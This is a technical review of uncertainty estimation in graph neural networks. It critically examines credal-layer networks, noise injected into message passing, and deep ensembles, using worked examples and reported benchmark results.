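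$$q_k^L = \frac{e^{a_k^L}}{e^{a_k^L} + \sum_{j \ne k} e^{a_j^U}}, \qquad q_k^U = \frac{e^{a_k^U}}{e^{a_k^U} + \sum_{j \ne k} e^{a_j^L}}$$

The lower probability of a class combines its lowest logit with the highest logits of the other classes, and the upper probability combines its highest logit with their lowest. The credal set contains every distribution within these bounds.

Total uncertainty is the highest entropy of any distribution in the set, aleatoric uncertainty is the lowest, and epistemic uncertainty is the difference. With two topics, midpoints of (1, 0) and half-widths of 0.5, the first topic's probability lies between 0.50 and 0.88. Entropy is highest at 0.50 (1 bit) and lowest at 0.88 (0.53 bits), so the epistemic uncertainty is 0.47 bits. If the half-widths were zero, the first topic's probability would be 0.73, and all 0.84 bits of entropy would be aleatoric.

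To train the network to produce wide intervals, the loss has two parts. One rewards high upper probabilities for the correct class on all labelled nodes, and the other rewards high lower probabilities for the correct class on only the hardest nodes, which make up between half and all of the training set. The hard nodes stand in for data that differ from the training set, but they still belong to classes seen in training, so the loss doesn't train the network on how wide its intervals should be for an unseen class.

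Tolloso and Bacciu trained one version on the last embedding and another on the joined embeddings of all layers, including the raw input features. They tested both on left-out classes. The heterophilic graphs were Chameleon, Squirrel and two citation networks, ArXiv and Patents, whose classes are based on publication year and grant date, respectively. The homophilic graphs were Coauthor, a network of computer scientists classed by field, and Reddit2, a network of posts classed by forum. The table gives AUROC in percent.

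| Dataset | Last layer, aleatoric | Last layer, epistemic | All layers, aleatoric | All layers, epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | 76.3 | 67.3 | 72.4 | 77.7 |
| Squirrel | 75.0 | 65.9 | 73.9 | 77.0 |
| ArXiv | 64.7 | 65.7 | 65.8 | 63.8 |
| Patents | 68.9 | 69.7 | 70.8 | 60.1 |
| Coauthor | 74.8 | 50.7 | 86.6 | 70.9 |
| Reddit2 | 70.6 | 69.4 | 66.4 | 67.3 |

Tolloso and Bacciu report that the all-layer version is the best method on every heterophilic graph. This is true only if one picks the better of its two scores for each graph, epistemic on the first two and aleatoric on the next two. A user without labelled examples of the unfamiliar classes couldn't make that choice. Using all layers improved the epistemic score, the one meant to detect unfamiliar nodes, on Chameleon, Squirrel and Coauthor but worsened it on the other three graphs. The largest gain was on Coauthor, a homophilic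 graph, where the theory predicts the least benefit.

The margins are also small compared with the noise. On Squirrel, the best all-layer score beats the best last-layer score by two points, with standard deviations of about 8 and 6 over five runs. On Chameleon, the paper's appendix gives the last-layer version's aleatoric score as 79.3% instead of 76.3%, which would put the last-layer version ahead. The two tables give different last-layer epistemic scores for Patents (69.7% and 66.7%).

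On Coauthor and Reddit2, both versions are much worse classifiers than an ordinary graph network, which is a serious drawback. On Coauthor, the ordinary network had an F1 score (a measure of classification performance) of 95.2% on familiar classes, compared with at most 75.4% for the all-layer version. On Reddit2, the scores were 79.5% and 27.3%. Tolloso and Bacciu call the decrease slight, which is fair for ArXiv but not for these two datasets. One could keep an ordinary network for predictions and use the credal one only to detect unfamiliar nodes, but the uncertainty estimates would then come from a different model than the predictions.

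*Random-Set Graph Neural Networks*, a follow-up by Woodley and colleagues, including Tolloso and Bacciu, returns to the last embedding. Its network assigns probability to sets of classes as well as to single classes. If it gives 0.5 to topic A, 0.2 to topic B and 0.3 to "A or B", then A's probability lies between 0.5 and 0.8, and the width of that interval, 0.3, is the measure of epistemic uncertainty.

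### Why the joint-layer results conflict

Tolloso and Bacciu also tested whether their results came from the joined embeddings or from the credal layer. They computed a nearest-neighbour distance on the joined embeddings of an ordinary network, much as JLDE does. The table compares the AUROC (in percent) of this distance with that of energy and of a nearest-neighbour distance on the last layer.

| Dataset | Energy | Nearest neighbours, last layer | Nearest neighbours, all layers |
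|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | 58.3 | 56.8 | 70.1 |
| Squirrel | 44.5 | 52.8 | 71.1 |
| ArXiv | 50.2 | 56.9 | 45.4 |
| Patents | 43.3 | 52.6 | 46.7 |
| Coauthor | 94.5 | 88.2 | 32.4 |
| Reddit2 | 43.9 | 65.6 | 36.6 |

Both studies find that joint distances beat plain energy on Chameleon and Squirrel, the only graphs they share. The JLDE paper reports that including early layers does no notable harm on homophilic graphs, but here it lowers performance by 56 points on Coauthor and 29 on Reddit2. It also lowers performance on two heterophilic graphs.

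The joined vector contains the last embedding, which alone was enough for 88.2% on Coauthor, so missing information can't be the reason. But a distance uses every coordinate in proportion to its scale. Suppose the last layer contributes an average of 1 to the squared distance for familiar nodes and 4 for unfamiliar ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If the values are normally distributed, the AUROC is 98%. Adding input features that contribute an average of 100 for both groups, with a standard deviation of 10, lowers the AUROC to 58%, even though the last layer's contribution hasn't changed.

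A credal layer can avoid this problem because it learns a weight for each coordinate. This may be why the all-layer credal network reached 86.6% on Coauthor with its aleatoric score, while the nearest-neighbour distance on the same kind of vector reached 32.4%.

Dilution can only push the AUROC towards 50%, so something else must have made unfamiliar nodes look closer than familiar ones. One possibility is that raw distances depend on how many features a node has. Coauthor's features come from the keywords of each author's papers. If each keyword counts as 0 or 1, an author with 10 keywords has a squared distance of 60 from a training author with 50 entirely different ones. An author with 50 keywords, 10 of them shared with the training author, has a squared distance of 80 and so looks less familiar. If authors in the left-out fields have fewer keywords, this effect would reverse the ranking.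 This is a guess, but it would be easy to check.

The raw input features may explain the difference between the studies, but the JLDE paper is unclear about whether its method includes them. Its formula joins the embeddings from the first layer onwards, while its pseudocode also includes the input features. If the experiments followed the formula, the input features are the most obvious explanation. If they followed the pseudocode, JLDE reached 80.8% on CoraML with the raw word features included, so something else must have caused the difference.

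Other differences could contribute. JLDE compresses each layer before joining it, whereas Tolloso and Bacciu define their joined vector without compression. They used GCNs and GraphSAGE networks with two or three layers. The JLDE paper uses residual networks that normalise each node's vector before every round of message passing, which may keep the layers on more similar scales.

ArXiv and Patents may be hard cases for any density score. Their left-out nodes are papers or patents from particular periods, and an abstract from one year can look much like an abstract from the next. No method scored above 65.8% on ArXiv.

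Even the encouraging results on Chameleon and Squirrel should be read with some caution, because Tolloso and Bacciu used the original versions of these graphs. Woodley and colleagues note that critics have found duplicate nodes in them, which leak information from the training set into the test set. If duplicates share their features, links and class, the leak would especially favour nearest-neighbour scores, because a test page from a class seen in training could have an exact copy in the training set, at a distance of zero, while a page from a left-out class could not.

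The JLDE paper used filtered versions of Chameleon and Squirrel, which have 61% and 57% fewer nodes. JLDE scored 61.5% and 54.7% on these, compared with 70.1% and 71.1% on the originals. Leakage probably doesn't fully explain the higher scores on the originals, because the same duplicates should also have helped the last-layer distance, which stayed below 57% on both graphs.

Tolloso and Bacciu's tuning also gave the credal networks an advantage over energy and the nearest-neighbour distance. They chose the credal networks' settings by how well the epistemic scores detected unfamiliar nodes in a validation set that included nodes from the left-out classes, but chose the ordinary network's settings by its F1 score. This advantage doesn't affect the comparison between the last-layer and all-layer credal versions.

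## Adding noise inside message passing

The scores described so far start from fixed embeddings, since a trained network computes the same embeddings every time it runs on the same graph. Another approach makes the embeddings random by adding noise during message passing. The variation in a node's final prediction then becomes part of its uncertainty.

Averaging over neighbours changes the noise too. Suppose two linked papers each receive noise with a variance of 1, and a layer then gives both papers the average of their two values. If the two noises have correlation $\rho$, the variance becomes $(1+\rho)/2$. It falls to 0.5 when the noises are independent, because they partly cancel, and stays at 1 when they are identical. A second layer leaves the variance unchanged because both papers now contain the same noise.

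The variance can therefore depend on things unrelated to how unusual a paper is. If every paper starts with independent noise of variance 1, a paper with three neighbours ends up with a variance of 0.25 and a paper with one neighbour with 0.5, even if both are equally unusual. To flag an unusual paper, the network has to give it more noise, but averaging then spreads the extra variance to its neighbours. If an unusual paper starts with a variance of 9 and its only neighbour with 1, both end up with 2.5.

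### Message passing as a random process

The model that Xu and Markovich used for their rewiring experiment, SISPDE, is built on a stochastic partial differential equation. It treats the layer number as a continuous time $t$:

$$dH = \big(\mathcal{L}H + F(H)\big)\,dt + G(H)\,dW$$

The first term is ordinary message passing, in which $\mathcal{L}$ mixes neighbours and $F$ is a small network. The second term adds random noise $dW$, which another small network, $G$, scales according to the embedding. At each step, a numerical solver draws noise for all nodes, multiplies it by $G(H)$, adds $F(H)$ and passes the sum through a graph network, which averages over neighbours.

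The noises of different nodes are correlated, with covariance matrix

$$K = \Big(\frac{2\nu}{\kappa^2} I + \Delta\Big)^{-\nu}$$

This is the Matérn kernel for graphs. Here the Laplacian $\Delta$ has each node's number of links on the diagonal and −1 for every link, $\kappa$ sets a length scale, and $\nu$ sets the smoothness. For two linked papers and $\kappa = 1$, the kernel gives these values:

| $\nu$ | Variance | Covariance | Correlation | Share of variance left after averaging |
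|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 63% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.41 | 70% |

Raising $\nu$ makes the noise more correlated but also much weaker. Xu and Markovich describe low $\nu$ as producing long-range dependence between nodes, which doesn't fit the correlations in small examples. The correlation between the two ends of a three-paper path is 0.05 at $\nu = 0.1$ and 0.09 at $\nu = 1$. The covariance falls from 0.049 to 0.033, but only because there is less noise overall. As $\nu$ approaches zero, $K$ approaches the identity matrix, so the noise becomes independent across nodes.

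SISPDE extends an earlier model, Graph Neural Stochastic Diffusion (GNSD). Xu and Markovich prove that the covariance of GNSD's noise is the Laplacian itself. If two papers are linked only to each other, their noises each have a variance of 1 and share a covariance of −1. The noises are therefore exact opposites, and averaging removes them unless the network scales them differently. On any graph, GNSD's noises add up to zero over all nodes. The variance of a node's noise equals its number of links, which seems a poor starting point for uncertainty, since papers with many links are often the easiest to classify.

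### Reading out the two kinds of uncertainty

The uncertainty estimate comes from running the network several times with different noise. Xu and Markovich describe predictive uncertainty as the entropy of the average prediction, rather than the energy of the mean logits. They associate aleatoric uncertainty with the distribution of final embeddings and epistemic uncertainty with the average entropy of the individual predictions, although the usual entropy decomposition counts that average as aleatoric.

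Other work in this line is also inconsistent. *Uncertainty Modeling in Graph Neural Networks via Stochastic Differential Equations* (2024) treats the variance of the embeddings as aleatoric, although the noise in its model is usually a constant that training doesn't adjust. In their survey of uncertainty on graphs, Chen and colleagues describe GNSD's noise as a way to quantify epistemic uncertainty and warn that such estimates depend critically on the choice of random process. In the two-paper example, the final variance can range from 0 to 1 depending on that choice alone.

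Training does not ensure that the noise reflects uncertainty. SISPDE minimises the average cross-entropy over noisy predictions. Cross-entropy is convex in the logits, so adding zero-mean noise to them can only raise the average loss. Training therefore favours less noise in the predictions for labelled papers, and no term in the loss increases the noise for unfamiliar ones.

### Detection with correlated noise

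Xu and Markovich tested SISPDE on three citation graphs and five graphs with low label informativeness, where a neighbour's class is little help in predicting a node's own. They used left-out classes, randomly generated links and Gaussian feature noise, and compared SISPDE with seven baselines. The table shows some of the results as AUROC in percent.

| Dataset | Left-out classes: GNNSafe | GNSD | SISPDE | Feature noise: GNNSafe | GNSD | SISPDE |
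|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 90.7 | 95.8 | 96.9 | 89.9 | 97.5 | 97.9 |
| PubMed | 76.3 | 79.9 | 81.5 | 86.9 | 98.6 | 99.1 |
| Roman-Empire | 60.9 | 56.4 | 69.5 | 53.6 | 62.1 | 63.4 |
| Amazon-Ratings | 51.8 | 53.9 | 54.2 | 50.6 | 53.3 | 53.4 |
| Minesweeper | 57.5 | 55.2 | 64.8 | 93.4 | 58.6 | 82.0 |
| Tolokers | 63.9 | 51.9 | 68.4 | 73.4 | 42.6 | 95.2 |

SISPDE is a strong detector in these tests. Xu and Markovich report that it came first or second in 71 of 72 comparisons, but their table shows 68, since it came third or fourth in four comparisons of false alarm rates. Its gains over GNSD are small on the citation graphs and Amazon-Ratings, and large on Tolokers and Minesweeper. But on left-out classes in those last two graphs, a baseline that ignores the links and trains on an auxiliary set of outliers did better than SISPDE, scoring 71.0% on Tolokers and 66.5% on Minesweeper.

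It is less clear that correlated noise produced the gains. The experiments don't include SISPDE with the noise switched off, which would be the most useful control. In the ablation of $\nu$, the best values were much lower on the five graphs with low label informativeness than on the citation graphs. Xu and Markovich take this as support for long-range dependence. But lower values make the noise closer to independent and, at a fixed $\kappa$, stronger, so the ablation can't separate the effect of the correlation pattern from that of the amount of noise.

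SISPDE's connection to over-smoothing is slight. Xu and Markovich mention over-smoothing only in an appendix, where they repeat an earlier claim that treating depth as continuous can reduce it. They didn't measure how similar the embeddings become or how detection changes with depth.

The exact kernel requires a matrix decomposition whose running time grows with the cube of the number of nodes, so for large graphs SISPDE approximates the kernel with polynomials of degree 30 to 100. Its forward pass took about as long as those of the other models, except on PubMed and Questions, where it was slower. *Hypergraph Neural Stochastic Diffusion* (2026) extends this approach to hypergraphs, whose links can join more than two nodes. It maps the noise from nodes to links, adjusts it to the local context, and maps it back.

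### An embedding as a mean plus random components

In September 2026, Xu and Markovich returned with two co-authors and a model that needs no random draws. Xu, Regol and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Uncertainty Representation for Graph Neural Networks via Doubly-Spectral Stochastic Expansion*, make every embedding a function of a single standard Gaussian variable $\omega$, shared by all nodes:

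$$h_v(\omega) = h_{v,0} + h_{v,1}\,\omega + h_{v,2}\,\frac{\omega^2-1}{\sqrt 2} + \dots$$

The functions of $\omega$ are normalised Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The coefficient $h_{v,0}$ is therefore the mean, and the squares of the other coefficients add up to the variance. For example, an embedding of $3 + 2\omega$ has mean 3 and variance 4. The highest power of $\omega$ is the order $P$. With $P = 0$ the network has no noise, and with $P = 1$ the embeddings are exactly Gaussian. The model, DSS-GNN, is "doubly spectral" because it splits embeddings into patterns over the graph as well as into these random components.

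A layer first applies two learned graph filters to every coefficient. One can average neighbours, and the other can emphasise differences between them. The layer then combines the results, evaluates the embedding at a few fixed values of $\omega$, multiplies by a weight matrix and applies ReLU at each value. Finally, it converts the outputs back into coefficients with

$$h_{v,m} = \sum_s \mu_s\, \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\tilde h_v(\omega_s)\big)\,\Psi_m(\omega_s)$$

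where $\tilde h_v$ is the embedding before ReLU, $\Psi_m$ is the polynomial of order $m$ and the weights $\mu_s$ sum to one.

The experiments use four values of $\omega$, but this example uses two, 1 and −1, each with weight 1/2. An embedding of $1 + 2\omega$ then has the values 3 and −1, which ReLU turns into 3 and 0. The new mean is (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5, and the new first coefficient is (3 − 0)/2 = 1.5. Without the random component $2\omega$, ReLU would have left the mean at 1, so the random components also affect the mean.

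Because all nodes share $\omega$, the noise doesn't average out as independent noise does. Two papers that both have noise $\omega$ keep a variance of 1 after averaging, while noises of $\omega$ and $-\omega$ cancel. Averaging changes the coefficients the same way it changes features. If the three papers in the path example have first coefficients of 10, 0 and 0, one round of plain averaging turns them into 5, 3.33 and 0. Paper a's variance drops from 100 to 25, and b's rises from 0 to 11. The second filter can counteract this, but over-smoothing could affect the random components as much as the mean.

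### From coefficients to probabilities

The last layer turns each coefficient into a vector of logits. With $Z_{v,n}$ as node $v$'s logit vector of order $n$, the logit covariance and the final probabilities are

$$\Sigma_v = \sum_{n=1}^{P} Z_{v,n} Z_{v,n}^\top, \qquad \bar p_v = \sum_s \mu_s\, \mathrm{softmax}\big(z_v(\omega_s)\big)$$

where $z_v(\omega_s)$ contains the logits at $\omega_s$. For detecting unfamiliar nodes, the model ignores the covariance and uses the energy of the mean logits $Z_{v,0}$. The next table shows a paper with mean logits of (2, 0) and $P = 1$, again with two values of $\omega$.

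| First-order logits | Total logit variance | Probability of first topic | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.88 | −2.13 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 0.74 | −2.13 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.88 | −2.13 |

The noise changes the probabilities only if it shifts the logits relative to each other, and it never changes the energy directly.

In trained networks, the noise hardly changes the probabilities either. Training minimises the cross-entropy of the mean logits, and most configurations add a penalty on the total logit variance. On each of 14 datasets, the averaged probabilities and the softmax of the mean logits predicted different classes for at most 0.21% of test nodes. Any benefit of the random components must therefore come from their effect on training, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge.

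### What the random components improve

Xu and colleagues measured the quality of the probabilities with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, summed over classes. Lower is better, and DSS-GNN scored lower than four uncertainty-aware baselines on all 14 datasets. The table separates the effect of the noise from that of the rest of the network.

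| Dataset | GCN | DSS-GNN, no noise | DSS-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.213 | 0.228 | 0.207 |
| Citeseer | 0.318 | 0.427 | 0.308 |
| PubMed | 0.215 | 0.162 | 0.156 |
| Minesweeper | 0.287 | 0.190 | 0.169 |
| Squirrel | 0.785 | 0.416 | 0.394 |
| Roman-Empire | 0.648 | 0.298 | 0.300 |

On heterophilic graphs such as Squirrel and Roman-Empire, most or all of the improvement over a GCN comes from the graph filters. The noise helps most on Citeseer, but mainly because the model does poorly there without it. Its accuracy was 65.4% without noise and 80.2% with noise, and a plain GCN was almost as good as the version with noise. Xu and colleagues say that the gains don't come from higher accuracy, which is hard to accept for Citeseer. The Brier score rewards both accuracy and calibration, and they don't report calibration error separately.

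Some of the baselines were also weak. One of them, G-ΔUQ, was 9.0% accurate on Texas, a graph with five classes. A simple spectral network without noise had a better Brier score than DSS-GNN on two small graphs, Texas and Wisconsin.

To detect unfamiliar nodes, Xu and colleagues add DSS-GNN as a side branch to a GCN. They also train this hybrid with examples of such nodes, as one version of GNNSafe does, and spread the energy over neighbours. The hybrid had the best AUROC in seven of eleven tests. For altered links on Cora, it reached 94.3%, compared with 90.6% for that version of GNNSafe.

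The ablation shows that the noise isn't responsible for DSS-GNN's results. On the same Cora test, in a separate set of runs, AUROC was 91.0%, 91.2%, 90.9% and 90.8% for $P$ from 0 to 3. Spreading the energy had a far larger effect, adding 14.5 points on that test and 18.2 on a test across different Twitch graphs, but lowering the score by 6.7 points for left-out topics on Cora. Without the GCN, DSS-GNN reached only 51.9% on the Twitch test, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because it trained there without unfamiliar examples.

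The noise slightly improved accuracy under distribution shift. In the three settings where Xu and colleagues isolated its effect, going from $P = 0$ to $P = 1$ raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.7 points.

They don't mention or measure over-smoothing, and their networks have only two or three layers. Their main theorem shows that a one-layer network can represent any random signal driven by $\omega$, but it doesn't address over-smoothing because its proof removes mixing between neighbours. The proof also assumes at least as many features as nodes, a condition that Cora doesn't meet.

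The method moderately increases training time and memory use. With $P = 2$, each training pass took 2.9 times as long as with $P = 0$ on Cora, but only 1.1 times as long on ogbn-arxiv, where memory use was 2.3 times as high. Giving the nodes more independent noise would require more computation, because each additional random variable multiplies the number of points on a full grid. Four variables with four values each would require 256 evaluations per layer instead of four.

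## Ensembles of graph networks that agree too much

We can also train several networks, instead of adding noise inside one, and measure how much their predictions differ. This method, called a deep ensemble, is a standard way to estimate epistemic uncertainty in neural networks of all kinds. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) describes a recipe in which all networks have the same architecture and train on the full dataset. They differ only in their random initial weights and the order of the training examples. The ensemble's prediction is the average of their predictions.

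An ensemble might reduce feature collapse, because networks with different initial weights may discard different features, so a paper with a typical embedding in one network could have an unusual one in another. But it can't undo the averaging over neighbours, which uses the same averaging weights in every GCN. In the three-paper path, b has the same value after one round of averaging wherever the unusual 10 started, so ten networks that predict b's topic from that value can't distinguish the cases any better than one can.

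### What the disagreement measures

For classification, the epistemic part of the entropy decomposition measures the disagreement. Regression has a similar split. If network $m$ of $M$ predicts a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$, and $\mu$ is the average of the means, the ensemble's variance is

$$\sigma^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m-\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

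Suppose two networks predict the traffic speed at a road sensor. One predicts 58 and the other 62, each with a variance of 25. The ensemble predicts 60, with an aleatoric variance of 25, an epistemic variance of 4 and a total of 29. A single network can estimate the aleatoric part, so extra networks mainly contribute the epistemic part to the uncertainty estimate. If both networks predict 60, the epistemic variance is zero.

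### The PEMS road network

In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (May 2026) tested how well deep ensembles estimate uncertainty on graphs. They began with PEMS, a road network where the task is to predict traffic speeds at some nodes from known speeds at others.

The experiment compared a single GCN and an ensemble of five GCNs with two alternatives. A Bayesian GCN learns a probability distribution over its weights instead of one value for each. A graph Gaussian process treats the speeds as a random signal that varies smoothly over the graph, using the same kind of Matérn kernel that SISPDE uses for its noise. The baseline predicts the mean and variance of the training speeds at every node.

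| Method | Typical error (RMSE) | Negative log-likelihood | The same with one matched variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 16.4 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| Single GCN | 13.5 | 2.51 | 1.18 |
| Ensemble of GCNs | 13.6 | 2.39 | 1.18 |
| Bayesian GCN | 13.4 | 1.32 | 1.17 |
| Graph Gaussian process | 11.1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The ensemble predicts speeds better than the constant guess does, but its negative log-likelihood is much worse. The single GCN already has this problem because its variances are too small. Disagreement between networks could have increased them, but the ensemble improves the negative log-likelihood by only 0.12, less than the standard deviation of 0.39 between runs of the single GCN. The ensemble's uncertainty was low almost everywhere and sometimes highest at nodes with known speeds.

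The last column, calculated from the errors, gives the score each method would get if it kept its predictions but used one variance everywhere, equal to its mean squared error. For Gaussian predictions, this score differs from the constant guess's score by the log of the ratio of the two errors, so the ensemble would get 1.37 + ln(13.6/16.4) = 1.18. The ensemble's own variances are therefore far worse than a single well-chosen variance.

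Vieira and colleagues take the Bayesian GCN's score of 1.32 as evidence that graph networks can produce useful uncertainty. The calculation makes this less convincing, because the Bayesian GCN would also score better with one matched variance for all nodes. It beats the constant guess because its predictions are better. Even the Gaussian process, whose uncertainty sensibly rises away from the known speeds, does not score better by varying its uncertainty between nodes. The matched variance has an advantage because it uses the test errors, but a validation set could provide a similar number.

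### Small gains on the other datasets

The study covers eight datasets. Besides PEMS and the citation graphs Cora and Citeseer, it uses Tolokers2, where the task is also to classify nodes, and MolHIV, where it is to classify whole molecules. The other three have numerical targets, one per node in Artnetviews and Chameleon and one per molecule in QM9. Vieira and colleagues used only 5% of QM9 to see what happens when data are scarce. For each dataset, they chose a common type of network that works well on it, such as a GCN or an attention network, and put five networks in each ensemble.

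| Dataset | Negative log-likelihood, single | Negative log-likelihood, ensemble | Calibration error, single | Calibration error, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 0.929 | 0.929 | 14.2% | 14.1% |
| Cora | 0.612 | 0.600 | 12.3% | 12.2% |
| Tolokers2 | 0.371 | 0.367 | 7.9% | 7.7% |
| MolHIV | 0.115 | 0.112 | 5.7% | 5.4% |
| Artnetviews | 0.993 | 0.958 | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Chameleon | 0.868 | 0.749 | 13.7% | 26.6% |
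| QM9 (5%) | 0.833 | 0.803 | 56.8% | 59.5% |

(For numerical targets, the calibration error compares how often the true value falls inside the predicted intervals with how often it should.)

The ensemble multiplies the likelihood of the test labels by $e$ raised to the difference between the two negative log-likelihoods. The gain is below 1% on Citeseer, Tolokers2 and MolHIV, and about 1% on Cora. Earlier computer vision papers reported gains of about 20%. The numerical targets show larger gains, typically around 5% and at most about 14%, on Chameleon. Ensembles of ten networks gave almost the same results as ensembles of five.

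If one network gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.6, the average is 0.7, and ensembling raises the likelihood by about 1% compared with a typical member. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.25 would raise it by 21%. A gain below 1% therefore rules out large disagreements on most nodes, but it doesn't show that the networks are practically identical, which is how Vieira and colleagues describe them.

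The comparison with computer vision is also loose, because the tasks and networks differ in many ways besides the graph. Training ensembles without a graph on the same eight datasets would have been a better control.

### Better predictions or better uncertainty?

Averaging several networks makes predictions slightly more accurate, which by itself improves the likelihood. To separate this effect from any improvement in uncertainty, Vieira and colleagues built two hybrids for the datasets with numerical node or molecule targets. Both use the ensemble's average prediction. DE-R takes its variance from a single network chosen at random, while DE-A averages the networks' variances and leaves out the disagreement between their predictions. For the road sensor above, both would predict 60 with a variance of 25, whereas the full ensemble has a variance of 29.

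On Artnetviews and QM9, both hybrids did nearly as well as the full ensemble, so almost all of the gain came from the average prediction. Disagreement among the networks mattered somewhat more on Chameleon. Calibration got worse on Chameleon and QM9 even though the likelihood improved. This could happen if the networks were already under-confident, since ensembling lowers their error and adds to their variance.

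The QM9 results also show that an ensemble can do little about poor variance estimates. The ensemble had a negative log-likelihood of 0.80. By the same calculation as for PEMS, its predictions would have had one of about 0.15 with a single matched variance.

This test doesn't work for classification, where the same probabilities represent both the prediction and its uncertainty. For classification, Vieira and colleagues compared the ensemble's negative log-likelihood with the average of its members'. By Jensen's inequality, the ensemble's value can't be higher than that average, and the two are equal only if all members give the correct class the same probability. If two members give it probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is 0.01. The difference was very small on all the classification datasets they tested, and the choice of random starting weights made more difference than ensembling.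 Sometimes the best single network nearly matched or even beat the ensemble.

The split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty also suggests that the ensemble members agree too much. On numerical targets, the epistemic variance was well below the aleatoric variance, whereas a computer vision study that Vieira and colleagues cite found epistemic variance about five times as large as aleatoric variance. On classification, the epistemic part rarely exceeded a tenth of the highest possible entropy. Vieira and colleagues call this epistemic collapse.

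The networks make similar predictions even though their weights differ. Averaging the weights of all members into one network usually gave worse results than a single member, and on numerical targets the averaged network's predictions were about as bad as a constant guess.

The networks' agreement would be appropriate if they had little left to learn, so testing them on unfamiliar data is more informative. Vieira and colleagues trained on nodes whose neighbours are rarely linked to each other and tested on nodes whose neighbours often are. Errors grew, but ensembling still didn't help much. On Artnetviews, the share of variance explained fell from 0.60 to 0.36, and the ensemble improved likelihood by less than 3%. On Tolokers2, the gain was below 1%.

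### Small disagreements can still rank nodes

An ensemble whose members have collapsed to nearly identical predictions could still be good at detecting unfamiliar nodes, because AUROC depends only on how the nodes rank by disagreement, while likelihood depends on the size of that disagreement.

In *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts*, Bazhenov, Kuznedelev and colleagues (2023) divided seven homophilic graphs by the nodes' popularity, their location in the graph or how densely linked their neighbours are. In each case they trained on one half and tested whether uncertainty scores could detect nodes from the other. Of the six methods they ranked on each graph, ensemble disagreement did best on average, particularly for shifts in location and density. For location, its average rank was 1.1, compared with 2.1 for the entropy of a single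 network. For popularity, single-network entropy did better, with an average rank of 1.4 compared with 2.1 for ensemble disagreement.

Networks that don't use graphs show a similar pattern. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, trained ensembles of increasingly wide networks on images of handwritten digits. As width increased, disagreement fell and accuracy stayed steady, but the AUROC for detecting images of clothing rose slightly. Kirsch suggests that a wide network already acts like an ensemble internally, so different wide networks have similar averages.

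Epistemic collapse is therefore not unique to graphs, and message passing may not be its only cause. But extreme width probably doesn't explain the results on Cora and Citeseer, where the GCNs had only 20 hidden units.

### How smooth predictions limit disagreement

Vieira and colleagues explain part of the collapse by the fact that message passing makes the predictions of linked nodes similar. If all networks also fit the training labels, they have little room to disagree at nodes close to the labelled ones. Their theorem has two assumptions:

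1. The predictions are smooth on average. Their expected Dirichlet energy, here the sum of squared differences between linked nodes' predictions, is at most $\rho$.
2. The predictions fit the training labels. At each labelled node, the expected squared error is at most $\varepsilon^2$.

Here "expected" means averaged over the randomness of training. Smoothness and fitting the labels are both needed. If the networks didn't have to fit the labels, adding a different constant to each one's predictions would make them disagree without changing any energy. If they didn't have to be smooth, they could differ in any way at the unlabeled nodes.

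Let $V$ be the variance between networks, added up over all nodes. If the networks fit the labels exactly, so that $\varepsilon = 0$, the theorem gives

$$V \le \frac{\rho - \mathcal{E}_{\min}}{\lambda_U}$$

$\mathcal{E}_{\min}$ is the lowest energy that any predictions matching the labels can have, and $\rho - \mathcal{E}_{\min}$ is the spare energy left for disagreement. $\lambda_U$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian after removing the rows and columns of the labelled nodes. It is small if some nodes are poorly connected to labelled ones. (The Laplacian here is the one in SISPDE's kernel.)

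If the fit is not exact, every number $\alpha > 0$ gives a bound, and the lowest of these bounds is the strongest:

$$V \le \frac{n\,\alpha\,\varepsilon^2 + (\rho - \mathcal{E}_{\min})}{\lambda_\alpha}$$

Here $n$ is the number of labelled nodes and $\lambda_\alpha$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the full Laplacian after adding $\alpha$ to the diagonal entries of the labelled nodes. In this version, $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$ allows an error of up to $\varepsilon$ at each label.

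A path of three nodes is enough to see why the theorem holds. The end nodes have labels 0 and 1, every network fits them exactly, and the middle node gets a prediction $m$ that varies between networks. The energy is

$$m^2 + (1-m)^2 = 2\left(m-\tfrac12\right)^2 + \tfrac12$$

so it can't be lower than 0.5, which it reaches at $m = 1/2$. If the expected energy is at most 0.7, then

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(m-\tfrac12\right)^2\right] \le 0.7 - 0.5$$

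and the expected squared distance of $m$ from 1/2 is at most 0.1. The variance is the expected squared distance from the mean, which is never larger than the expected squared distance from any other number. The variance of $m$ is therefore at most (0.7 − 0.5)/2 = 0.1. The 2 in this formula is $\lambda_U$, because the middle node has two links. An ensemble in which half the networks predict 0.18 and the other half 0.82 reaches this limit.

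The general proof follows the same steps. The expected energy of the networks' deviations from their mean equals the networks' expected energy minus the energy of the mean. The mean also fits the labels, so its energy is at least $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$, and the expected energy of the deviations is at most the spare energy. Dividing this limit by $\lambda_U$ gives a limit on the variance.

The bound is much looser far from labelled nodes. Suppose one labelled node has a tail of ten unlabelled nodes attached to it. If every node has the same prediction as the labelled one, the energy is 0, so $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$ is 0. The smallest eigenvalue is about 0.022, so a spare energy of 0.2 allows a total variance of about 9.

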